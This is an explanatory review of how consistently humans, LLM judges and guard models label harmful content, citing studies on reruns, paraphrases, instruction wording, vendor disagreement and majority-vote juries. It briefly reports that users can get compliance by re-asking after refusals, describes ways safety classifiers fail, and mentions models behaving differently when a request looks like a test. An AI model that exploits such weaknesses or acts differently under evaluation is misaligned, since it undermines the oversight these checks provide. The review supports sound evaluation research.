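The DICES raters judged each conversation once, so their ratings don't show whether they would give the same answers again. If 100 people split evenly over whether a post is harmful, they might all hold firm views, or they might all be undecided and equally likely to answer either way on a given day. One round of ratings can't distinguish these cases. A second round a month later could, because people with firm views would all repeat their answers, but only about half of the undecided people would.

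Researchers often report how well annotators agree with each other, but rarely how well they agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested this by having people label the same items for hate speech on separate occasions, in English or German. They expected labels to be less stable when people switched language, but did not find this. People did, however, agree with their own earlier labels significantly less often than dataset builders implicitly assume. This matters most where an item has only one human label, as most items in SalamahBench do. After the trial with 500 requests, each of the remaining 10,254 went to one expert, and some of those labels would probably change if the same expert labelled the requests again.

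A person's standard can also drift in one direction. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people looked at a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and identified the blue ones. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the experimenters warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. In other experiments, people began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare, and to reject innocuous research proposals as unethical once unethical ones became rare.

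Judging the research proposals comes closest to judging harm. If the effect carries over to moderation, moderators on a platform that has removed its worst posts may start removing milder ones they used to leave up, even though the rule hasn't changed. Researchers who collect human labels in two rounds should therefore keep the proportion of clearly harmful items the same in both. A pinned model that receives each post in a separate request doesn't see the earlier posts, so its standard can't shift in this way. Its successor's standard could shift if the developer trains the new model on labels from people whose standard has shifted.

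### What human disagreement says about a model's flips

When a model flips on a conversation that split the DICES panel evenly, its new verdict matches as many raters as its old one, but that does not excuse the flip. The DICES raters are separate people with their own views, while a company deploys one system and applies one set of rules to everybody. Two users who post the same joke a week apart can reasonably expect the same treatment, whichever verdict is right, even if a hundred people would have split over it. Teams of human moderators are inconsistent too, as when Meta's moderators went back and forth over an Arabic post, so a model that occasionally flips may still be more consistent than the people it replaced. How far human disagreement should determine how concerned we are about flips is a separate question.

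The choice of human figure also matters. Agreement between two strangers on the DICES panel is most like agreement between two companies' models, and a person's agreement with their own earlier labels is most like the rerun baseline. A version change falls somewhere between these, because the new model usually inherits some of the old one's training data and written rules. The closest human equivalent in these studies is in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, where a third annotator labelled 100 election tweets using guidelines that the first two annotators had worked out, and reached a kappa of 0.62 with one of those two.

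## One model, asked twice or in other words

Because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, it can give two different verdicts on the same post even when the model, post and rule stay the same. Suppose an LLM judge labels a post harmful with probability *p*. Two independent runs disagree when one returns "harmful" and the other "safe", which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99.

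The rerun baseline for a whole test set is the average chance of a flip across its items, so a few undecided items can account for most of it. If 900 posts have a verdict probability of 0.99 and 100 have one of 0.5, about 68 verdicts should flip between two runs, 50 of them among the 100 undecided posts. Taking the majority verdict of three runs cuts the chance of a flip from 18% to 5% for a post at 0.9, but leaves it at 50% for a post at 0.5.

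### Repeated runs

Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it picks words in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Larsen (2025) measured the effect on refusals in *The Instability of Safety*. Four small models each answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, giving 20 replies per request from each model. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The share of requests that received more than one label ranged from 18% for Gemma 3 to 28% for Qwen 3. The table shows how many requests received more than one label across the five replies at a single temperature.

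| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These percentages include every request where even one reply in five differed, so they are higher than the rate at which two runs would disagree. A model that refuses a request 90% of the time gives mixed answers in 41% of sets of five, but any two of its replies differ only 18% of the time. Larsen's averages imply that two Llama replies would receive different labels on just under 3% of requests at temperature 0 and on 12% to 13% at temperature 1.

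Some changes are only between refusal and partial help. Over all 20 replies, an average of 24.9% of requests received mixed labels. When Larsen reduced the three labels to two, the average fell to 17.8% with partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% with partial help counted as refusal. Requests involving copyright were by far the least stable. For 89% of these 112 requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies received the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much.

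Users can exploit this instability by asking again. Larsen calculated that where a model complied at least once in the 20 replies, a user would typically need only two attempts to get a compliant answer.

Larsen also checked the judge's consistency, which is more relevant to harm verdicts than what the models wrote. The models sometimes produced the same reply more than once, so Larsen could see whether the judge labelled identical text identically. At temperature 1, the judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama replies and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 replies. Many of these replies are probably stock refusals, which are easy to label, so the judge may well be less consistent on difficult ones.

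In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both images and text, an LLM judge scored the same outputs three times. The average scores barely changed, but a steady average, like a steady flag rate, can hide changes in individual judgments.

### Rewording the text

A user who rewords a post gives the model a new input, so the verdict can flip even at temperature 0. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied such flips in six guard models: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for testing hate speech detectors, and had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write the responses. The same model then paraphrased each response and discarded any paraphrase it judged to differ in meaning.

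The guard models scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. Both are refusals, but the guard model labelled the second one unsafe.

The table shows the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase received a different label from the original. Its columns group the responses by the original's score. "Ambiguous" means only that the guard model gave the original a middling score, not that people disagreed about it.

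| Guard model | Safe (0.75 and above) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Unsafe (up to 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

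With this way of counting, the flip rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has a 10% chance of flipping the label, ten independent paraphrases will flip 65% of responses at least once. A reported rate of 50% with ten paraphrases would require only about a 7% chance of a flip for each one. Real paraphrases are not independent, since a response close to the threshold will tend to flip under many of them. Even so, a platform that compared each post with a single rewording would find fewer flips than the table shows.

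The highest rates may also come from very few responses. Pinneri and Louizos report percentages without the number of responses in each group, but each percentage implies a minimum group size. A rate of 83.33% requires at least six responses. When they divide the responses at the threshold instead of into three bands, Llama Guard 8B has a flip rate of 59.09% on the unsafe side, which requires at least 22 responses. The minimums for the other five models range from 32 to 59. The 23.55% for the larger Granite Guardian requires at least 242 responses, so the lowest rate in the ambiguous column is also one of the best supported.

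Some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen's filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Keeping only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but then it missed most of the true paraphrases. In another of their examples, Llama Guard's score falls from 0.50 to 0.02 when "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" becomes "They should go back to their own country". The first sentence could come from a legal notice and the second is a familiar taunt, so some difference in their scores is reasonable.

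The contrast between the columns is more reliable than any single rate because both columns use the same counting rule and filter. Flips occurred for fewer than 1% of the confidently safe responses and at least 23% of the ambiguous ones.

LLM judges can be sensitive to wording too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of their 300 English replies on regulated advice and automated decisions in ten ways. Four of the six judges gave matching safety verdicts about 98% of the time, compared with 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Haiku nevertheless had the highest agreement after correction for chance (0.65), because it used both labels often, while the steadier judges called nearly everything safe. Some rewrites made a recommendation more enthusiastic or more cautious, which could reasonably affect whether financial advice is safe.

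### Training a guard model to ignore wording

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to give similar scores to all paraphrases of a response. For each set of paraphrases, they calculated a target score and penalised the model according to how far each paraphrase's score was from it. This method needs no human labels, but its results depend heavily on the choice of target. When they used the average score, flips became rare, but the models drifted towards classifying everything as safe. Accuracy fell slightly on BeaverTails, a separate set of replies that people had labelled for safety.

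Their preferred target allows for outliers. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is close to the less safe majority. If a few score as much less safe, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th percentile, slightly on the cautious side.

With this target, the average flip rate across the three bands and six models fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five models and fell by 0.1 points for the smaller Granite Guardian. Both ShieldGemma models still got just over half of the BeaverTails replies wrong.

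The fall in flips is less impressive than it looks, because that average gives the small ambiguous and unsafe groups the same weight as the much larger safe group. Among responses that scored 0.5 or more, flips became more common in five of the six models after training, rising from 0.84% to 3.56% in the smaller ShieldGemma, for example. Most responses scored in that range, so the total number with a flip may have gone up.

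Training also affected calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are safe. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.28 to 0.19 for the smaller Llama Guard and from 0.26 to 0.18 for the larger. It grew from 0.05 to 0.09 and from 0.09 to 0.13 for the two Granite Guardians, which were the best calibrated before training. A developer can also improve calibration by rescaling the scores afterwards, but the usual method never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't remove any flips.

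### Rewording the instructions

An LLM judge's verdict also depends on how the developer words its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six chatbots' replies to 400 harmful requests. It labelled 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful under one version and 37.5% under another, so the verdict changed for at least 24% of them. For GPT-4.1's replies, the rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

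Most of the variation came from surface phrasing. The 12 versions were four formats with three phrasings each, and for most of the chatbots the same phrasing gave the highest rate in every format. In two of the formats, that phrasing described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the others used "senior AI safety evaluator" or "expert in AI safety assessment". Random noise would not consistently favor one phrasing, so the phrasing seems to have shifted the judge's implicit threshold. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate.

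Zhang ran each version only once, so some of the individual flips may still be noise. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and a different Zhang (2026) separate such noise from the effect of rewording. They give each item to a judge four times, twice in each of two wordings, and compare the judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement on identical wording. If a judge agrees with itself on 96% of items with identical wording and on 90% across wordings, rewording has reduced its agreement by six points.

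This subtraction is misleading for an erratic judge. A judge that answers yes or no at random gives the same answer twice half the time, whatever the wording, so the subtraction shows no effect from rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore disregard any result where agreement on identical wording is below 90%. They tested 25 judges on four tasks, none of which involved harm: checking facts, rating summaries, comparing passages and comparing answers. Rewording reduced agreement on all four.

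*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges 20 times on each of ten questions with each of two equivalent instructions. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the answer the judge chose most often changed with the instruction. Using the majority of 20 runs removes much of the random noise, although an evenly divided judge could still switch by chance.

### Ambiguous questions or unreliable models

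When a model changes its answer on a hard case, the model may be unreliable, or the question may have no clear answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) argues for unreliability, though its evidence comes from regulations rather than cases of harm. Four models read individual requirements from sources such as the EU AI Act and decided whether a fixed procedure could check each one or it needed judgement. For example, a program can check whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate.

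Rhodes treated a requirement as borderline if the four models disagreed about it, and used requirements on which they agreed as controls. A program placed each requirement in several neutral templates, which changed the surrounding words but not the meaning. Claude Opus contradicted itself on 33% of the borderline requirements and 5% of the controls, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%. Claude Sonnet's rates were closer together, at 13% and 10%, and Llama 3.1 contradicted itself more often on the controls (27%) than on the borderline requirements (20%).

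Random variation explains little of this, because Opus, GPT-4o and Llama reproduced 97% to 99% of their original labels when Rhodes repeated the exercise months later. The way Rhodes chose the borderline requirements may explain more, because a requirement that four models disagree about is more likely to be close to any one model's dividing line.

Rhodes argues that if the requirements themselves were ambiguous, the models would show uncertainty about the same points, hedge in similar ways and keep the same interpretation when the wording changed. Instead they gave firm, opposite answers. On regulatory text, GPT-4o classified 74% of the checkable requirements as needing judgement, while Llama classified 37% of those needing judgement as checkable.

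But the models could not have hedged, because Rhodes's instructions allowed only two labels. An undecided person who has to answer yes or no sounds as firm as anyone else, and two undecided people will often contradict each other. At temperature 0, a model gives the more likely label whether its probability is 51% or 99%. Consistent leanings don't rule out ambiguity either, since people interpreting a vague standard also have leanings. The white men on the DICES panel, for instance, chose "safe" more often than the panel as a whole.

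One result is harder to explain as genuine uncertainty. GPT-4o was the least likely of the four models to call a regulation checkable. But on the rules for a company's credit agent, it was the most likely to call a rule checkable when the rule needed judgement, and it did so for 71% of them. There were only 24 such rules, so the exact figure is uncertain, but general caution would not produce this reversal.

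Allowing a third label, such as "unclear", or recording each label's probability would test the argument more directly. Rhodes accepts that reasonable people would disagree about some of the requirements, and replies that a model's single confident label is then meaningless. That reply also applies to moderation. If a neutral rewording reverses a verdict on a post, the platform learns little about the post from the original verdict, whether or not a right answer exists.

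### Verdicts that should change but don't

A judge could pass all of these stability tests by ignoring its instructions and calling everything safe. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges for this rigidity, three of them built specifically for safety, in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They changed the definition of safety and counted how many verdicts changed with it. Under one new definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm.

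On a set of prompts in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Leaving out the original definition made almost no difference to their accuracy. The judges seem to have been applying a boundary learned in training all along.

The judges could follow a strange rule when it didn't conflict with their training. Most correctly applied a definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya did worse on prompts that were harmful in the ordinary sense, getting 15% to 45% of them wrong. When Alloula and colleagues renamed the labels "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges made more than twice as many of the required changes.

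In a separate experiment, the judges received explanations of terms they might not know. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, their average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations of regional terms in the four-language set did not consistently raise scores, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms. Low sensitivity to added context is a fault only when the context contains new information that matters to the verdict.

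The type of content may explain why a new definition of harm has little effect on judges' labels even though rephrasing changed the labels Zhang's judge gave. In Zhang's study, the share of replies labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points for copyright but by no more than 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright requests were also the least stable in Larsen's study of refusals. Training has probably given models a firm boundary for subjects such as self-harm and a loose one for copyright. A company that rewrites its policy on self-harm might therefore be reassured by how few labels flip, even though the judge is still applying the old policy.

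### Consistent but wrong

Training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the winners. If the model's choice depended on which argument came first, the pair counted as a tie.

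On ambiguous dilemmas with two options, swapping the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five choices fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and the rate at which it accepted the user's framing of a personal problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. In 44% of conflicts, it sided with the narrator whichever party was telling the story, almost the same as before training.

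Even the gain in consistency was limited to one kind of task. When the trained model judged other people's arguments, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The study covers one small model giving moral opinions, and the training rewarded good arguments rather than consistency itself. The study shows that the two can diverge, but not how often they would in a harm classifier.

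*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two untrained judges rate the general quality of answers three times, and found the same divergence. Llama 3 8B repeated its rating exactly more often than Qwen 2.5 7B (97.3% against 92.3%), but its ratings agreed less with human ratings.

Agreement between models can be misleading too. When Rhodes gave the four models a longer rubric with worked examples, they disagreed on 34% of the requirements from the EU AI Act, down from 65%. Across all the regulatory text, they agreed on 71 requirements that they had disputed under the shorter rubric. Their shared answers matched reference labels assigned by another language model on about 58% of these. A majority vote under the shorter rubric had matched about 49%, so the extra guidance helped a little, but calling all 71 checkable would have matched 75%.

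## Different companies' models on the same content

Models from different companies are trained on different data, apply different lists of prohibited content and score text on different scales, so they have more reasons to disagree than one model judging the same post twice. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on hate speech: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Newer models have since replaced the four language models, but OpenAI's endpoint was probably running the September 2024 model that the company still offered in June 2026.

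Fasching and Lelkes built about 1.3 million sentences from interchangeable parts. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, such as "are a plague on society". Most also ended with an incitement, ranging from a call to protest to a call for extermination. With 70 possible incitements or none, this gave 958,500 hateful sentences. That total fits 54 hostile phrases, although the paper mentions 55. The remaining sentences were positive or neutral.

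On a scale from 0 to 1, the hateful sentences averaged 0.943 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.797 on Mistral Large, but 0.569 on GPT-4o and 0.514 on Perspective. The gap was wider for some groups. Sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.417 on OpenAI's, while the other five systems averaged between 0.464 and 0.739.

Scores varied least for sentences about sexual orientation (a standard deviation of 0.194), gender (0.223) and race (0.231). They varied most for education and interest groups (both 0.311) and class (0.296). Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect, because sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.822 and had little room to score higher, while those about interest groups averaged 0.500. The companies may also disagree about whom a hate speech rule protects. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition, and a rule limited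 to characteristics such as race and religion would not cover "woke people".

### Scores on different scales

The endpoints' scores represent confidence that a text is prohibited, while the language models rated severity from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "moderate hate speech". Fasching and Lelkes apparently converted 1 to 0 and 10 to 1, so GPT-4o's 0.464 for "woke people" would be about 5.2 out of 10. That would mean the model rated the average sentence as moderately hateful, not that it was unsure whether the sentence was hateful. A gap of 0.526 between two companies' scores therefore does not mean that they would label 52.6% of the sentences differently.

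The sentences Fasching and Lelkes tested ranged from complaints that a group is "too sensitive" to calls for its extermination, so a system that can tell these apart should give a wide spread of scores. But they also treat a wide spread within one system as a sign of inconsistency. The middle half of the scores from OpenAI's endpoint covered a range of 0.747, compared with 0.014 for Mistral's, which gave nearly every sentence the same high score.

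Repetition is a better test of consistency. Fasching and Lelkes gave each of the four language models 1,000 sentences with ten different sets of instructions, and repeated each set ten times. Every model's answers were consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9 for both scores and labels. Random variation and the wording of the instructions therefore explain little of the disagreement between these models.

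Platforms act on labels. The paper doesn't report how often two systems gave a sentence the same label, but it does estimate their thresholds for flagging one. Mistral's endpoint flagged sentences that scored above 0.629, and OpenAI's began flagging at about 0.40. For each language model and group, Fasching and Lelkes estimated the score at which the model was as likely to flag a sentence as not. That score was typically between 0.4 and 0.6 for DeepSeek V3, but it was close to zero for Claude and GPT-4o when a sentence contained the most severe anti-Black slur.

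They suggest that thresholds that vary by group may reflect bias. The estimates are weak evidence of this, because the models were instructed to write the label before the number, so the number can't have determined the label. Also, if a model flags almost every sentence about a group, there are hardly any unflagged sentences to help locate a threshold. Flagging nearly all of them would be reasonable, since most of these sentences are openly hateful and few informed people would dispute that.

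### Praise that contains a slur

The positive sentences come closer to borderline cases. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Different scales can hardly explain this, because the endpoints also ranked the sentences differently. Mistral's scored the praise higher than hostile sentences about Christians (0.970), and OpenAI's scored it far lower than those sentences (0.814). Fasching and Lelkes count the high score as a false positive, but a platform that bans praise of hate groups would want the sentences flagged.

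Other sentences paired praise with a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people". For anti-Black slurs, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. A platform that switched between the two systems would probably reverse most of its decisions on such sentences. The Arabic post that divided Meta's moderators raised a similar question, whether a favourable use of a slur is still harmful.

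The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which system is closer to public opinion. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems with human perceptions of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. Even if the companies' systems agreed, they could all be wrong. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services, including OpenAI's and Perspective, and found that all five missed hate expressed in coded language and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs.

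### Real news articles

Companies also disagree about text that people have published. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Oracle, which told advertisers whether a web page was safe to advertise on. These ratings are not judgments of harm, since a brand may avoid an accurate report of a murder even if the report harms nobody.

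Of the 583 articles that two firms rated, they disagreed on 23%. Of the 89 that all three rated, they were not unanimous on 42%. The second figure is higher mainly because three firms have more chances to disagree. When they split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the average pair disagreed on about 28% of these articles. Alpha between pairs of firms ranged from 0.19 to 0.53.

Some of the disagreement comes from different rules. Integral checks 29 categories, DoubleVerify 17 and Oracle 10, and Smith and colleagues generally counted an article as unsafe if it fell into any of them. But the firms also disagreed within categories they shared. Of the 31 articles that Oracle or Integral flagged for hate speech, both flagged only four. Some disagreements were also over clear cases, such as an article about a Samsung phone update that Integral rated as high risk for drugs.

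### Judges with the same instructions

Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six LLM judges the same instructions and the same replies, so different category lists can't explain their disagreements. On English replies to requests about violence, crime and self-harm, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On English replies that gave regulated advice or helped with automated decisions, pairs agreed 74% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

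Raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance (kappa) differ even more in the individual judges' averages across six languages. On the regulated replies, GPT-4o-mini matched the other judges 84.7% of the time with a kappa of 0.07, and Gemma 3 matched them 84.6% of the time with a kappa of 0.02. Most of the judges called nearly every reply safe, so they would have matched often even if they disagreed about which ones were unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies unsafe and matched the others only 44.9% of the time.

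Haiku accounts for most of the raw disagreement but not for the low kappa. The published averages imply that, without Haiku, pairs of judges would agree on about 93% of replies, but kappa would still be only about 0.07. The remaining judges seldom called the same replies unsafe.

Haiku may have followed the instructions most closely. Their examples of unsafe content included advice in regulated fields, "where bad guidance can have negative consequences". The reason Haiku gave for its verdicts was that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges seem to have applied the example less literally.

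Agreement also depended on the question. For the English replies on violence and other overt harms, alpha was 0.90 on whether the chatbot had refused, 0.60 on whether the reply was safe and 0.03 on whether it was culturally sensitive. Measuring agreement on refusals will therefore tend to overstate agreement on harm.

### Why the reported kappas differ

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested three guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The models judged 6,920 chatbot replies to harmful questions. The chatbots had received either no documents or selected Wikipedia articles. The reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 covers the three guard models and a fourth "rater", a label for whether the reply contained the expected harmful answer. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two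 pairs that include ShieldGemma.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five general language models judge chatbots' replies to harmful requests made through text, images, video and sound. The judges' overall kappa of 0.76 is an average over three questions: whether the chatbot understood the request, whether its reply was harmful and whether it refused. For harm alone, kappa was 0.72 and pairs of judges agreed 87.5% of the time. Both figures for harm may be too high. The judges voted 5–0 on 65.8% of replies, 4–1 on 22.6% and 3–2 on 11.6%, which would mean that pairs agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.64.

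Kappa can change a great deal with the items and the question, so these two studies don't show that general models agree with each other better than guard models do. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), the guard models Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.84 on 200 replies to a standard set of harmful requests. WildGuard was labelling refusals, and the researchers counted Llama Guard's "safe" as a refusal. They also chose 135 refusals and 65 other replies, so neither label was rare.

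*MUSE* (2026) compared WildGuard with a GPT-5.2 judge that assessed whether a chatbot had complied with a harmful request. The two agreed on 98.3% of single exchanges but only 78% of replies from longer conversations. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell less (from 0.65 to 0.53), probably because harmful replies were rare among the single exchanges.

| Study | Models and question | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
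|---|---|---|---|
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Six judges, safety of regulated advice and decisions (English) | 74% | −0.04 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Six judges, safety of replies about overt harms (English) | 92% | 0.60 |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Llama Guard and WildGuard, harm | about 90% (calculated from kappa and flag rates) | 0.66 |
| *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* | Llama Guard on safety, WildGuard on refusal | 93% | 0.84 |
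| *MUSE* | WildGuard on harm, GPT-5.2 on compliance, single exchanges | 98% | 0.65 |
| *MUSE* | WildGuard on harm, GPT-5.2 on full or partial compliance, longer conversations | 78% | 0.53 |
| Pan and colleagues | Five judges, harm | 87.5% | 0.72 |

None of these studies specifically selected items that people disagreed about, so agreement on borderline cases is probably lower than most of these figures suggest.

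### Majority votes

Some researchers deal with disagreement by using a jury, a group of models that decides by majority vote. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The improvement is smaller when the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested three LLM judges, individually and as a jury, on chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. They adapted 16 messages from published case descriptions and collected replies from four chatbots. The judges answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated a delusion. Agreement with the agreed verdicts of two human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for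 Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi K2 and 0.74 for the jury.

The jury's vote therefore did no better than the best judge. But it beat the average judge (0.66), and a developer without human labels wouldn't know which judge was best. The jury's results varied widely by question, from 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help to 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion, which takes more interpretation. These figures are rough because there were only 64 replies per question and the human raters had no clinical training.

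A jury also limits the effect of a version change. If a developer replaces one of five judges and keeps the other four fixed, a verdict can flip only where the vote was 3–2 and the old judge was in the majority. Pan and colleagues report 3–2 votes on 11.6% of replies, so replacing one judge would flip at most about 7% of verdicts on average (three-fifths of 11.6%), and that many only if the new judge disagreed with the old one on every reply where a flip was possible.

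A majority verdict alone doesn't show that division, because "harmful" could mean 5–0 or 3–2. Pan and colleagues avoided this by sending every 3–2 split to human reviewers. They also compared the jury's verdicts on 500 replies with the majority verdicts of three people, and the two agreed about harm on 89.6%. The researchers analyzed 39 disagreements and attributed 24 (61.5%) to borderline severity, ten to cultural context and five to clear errors by the models. Agreement of 89.6% implies 52 disagreements, so 13 are unaccounted for. Still, borderline cases seem to cause much of the disagreement that remains after a vote.

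A majority vote can also overrule the only judge that applied the instructions as written, as could have happened with Haiku on regulated advice. A model's verdict also counts on subjects that its own rules don't cover. Indira Saravanan and Fraser labelled a reply unsafe if at least two of their three guard models flagged it. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, but none is specifically for fraud. The table shows the share of replies flagged in some of the categories.

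| Category | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

On fraud, the jury flagged fewer replies than either Llama Guard or WildGuard. ShieldGemma almost never voted "unsafe", so the jury usually flagged a reply only when the other two both did. A platform that switched from Llama Guard or WildGuard to the jury would therefore become more lenient on fraud, even if no one had decided that it should.

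### Replacing one supplier with another

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have similar overall flag rates on these replies, 14.1% and 16.9%, but those rates and the kappas for ShieldGemma imply that replacing Llama Guard with ShieldGemma would flip about 14% of the verdicts. About four in ten of the replies that Llama Guard flagged would pass, and a larger number that it passed would be flagged. Switching to WildGuard would let through only about 15% of the replies that Llama Guard flagged, even though WildGuard's overall flag rate is further from Llama Guard's.

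The platform could adjust the new model's threshold until it flagged the same share of posts as the old one, but that would not restore the old verdicts. If the new model gives almost no weight to fraud, a lower threshold will mostly catch more posts on the subjects it already flags. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* acknowledges that safety policies differ between guard models. A platform that changes supplier therefore adopts some of the new supplier's rules, unless the new model can apply the platform's own policy.

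Switching judges can also change a study's results. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared how chatbot families behave when a request looks like a test, using a Qwen model to judge their replies. The differences between families shrank when Llama Guard judged the same 5,040 replies. The Qwen judge counted a reply as harmful only if it supplied the harmful content requested, while Llama Guard also flagged replies that merely touched on dangerous subjects, including some refusals.

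A platform's best protection is to run the old and new suppliers' models on the same posts before switching, and to count the changed verdicts in each category and direction. Human reviewers can then check a sample of those changes against the platform's own rules. Even a small test of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma would have revealed the gap on fraud.

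## Old and new versions compared on the same items

Retraining alone can change a classifier's verdicts. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights of the classifier's last layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as a published version.

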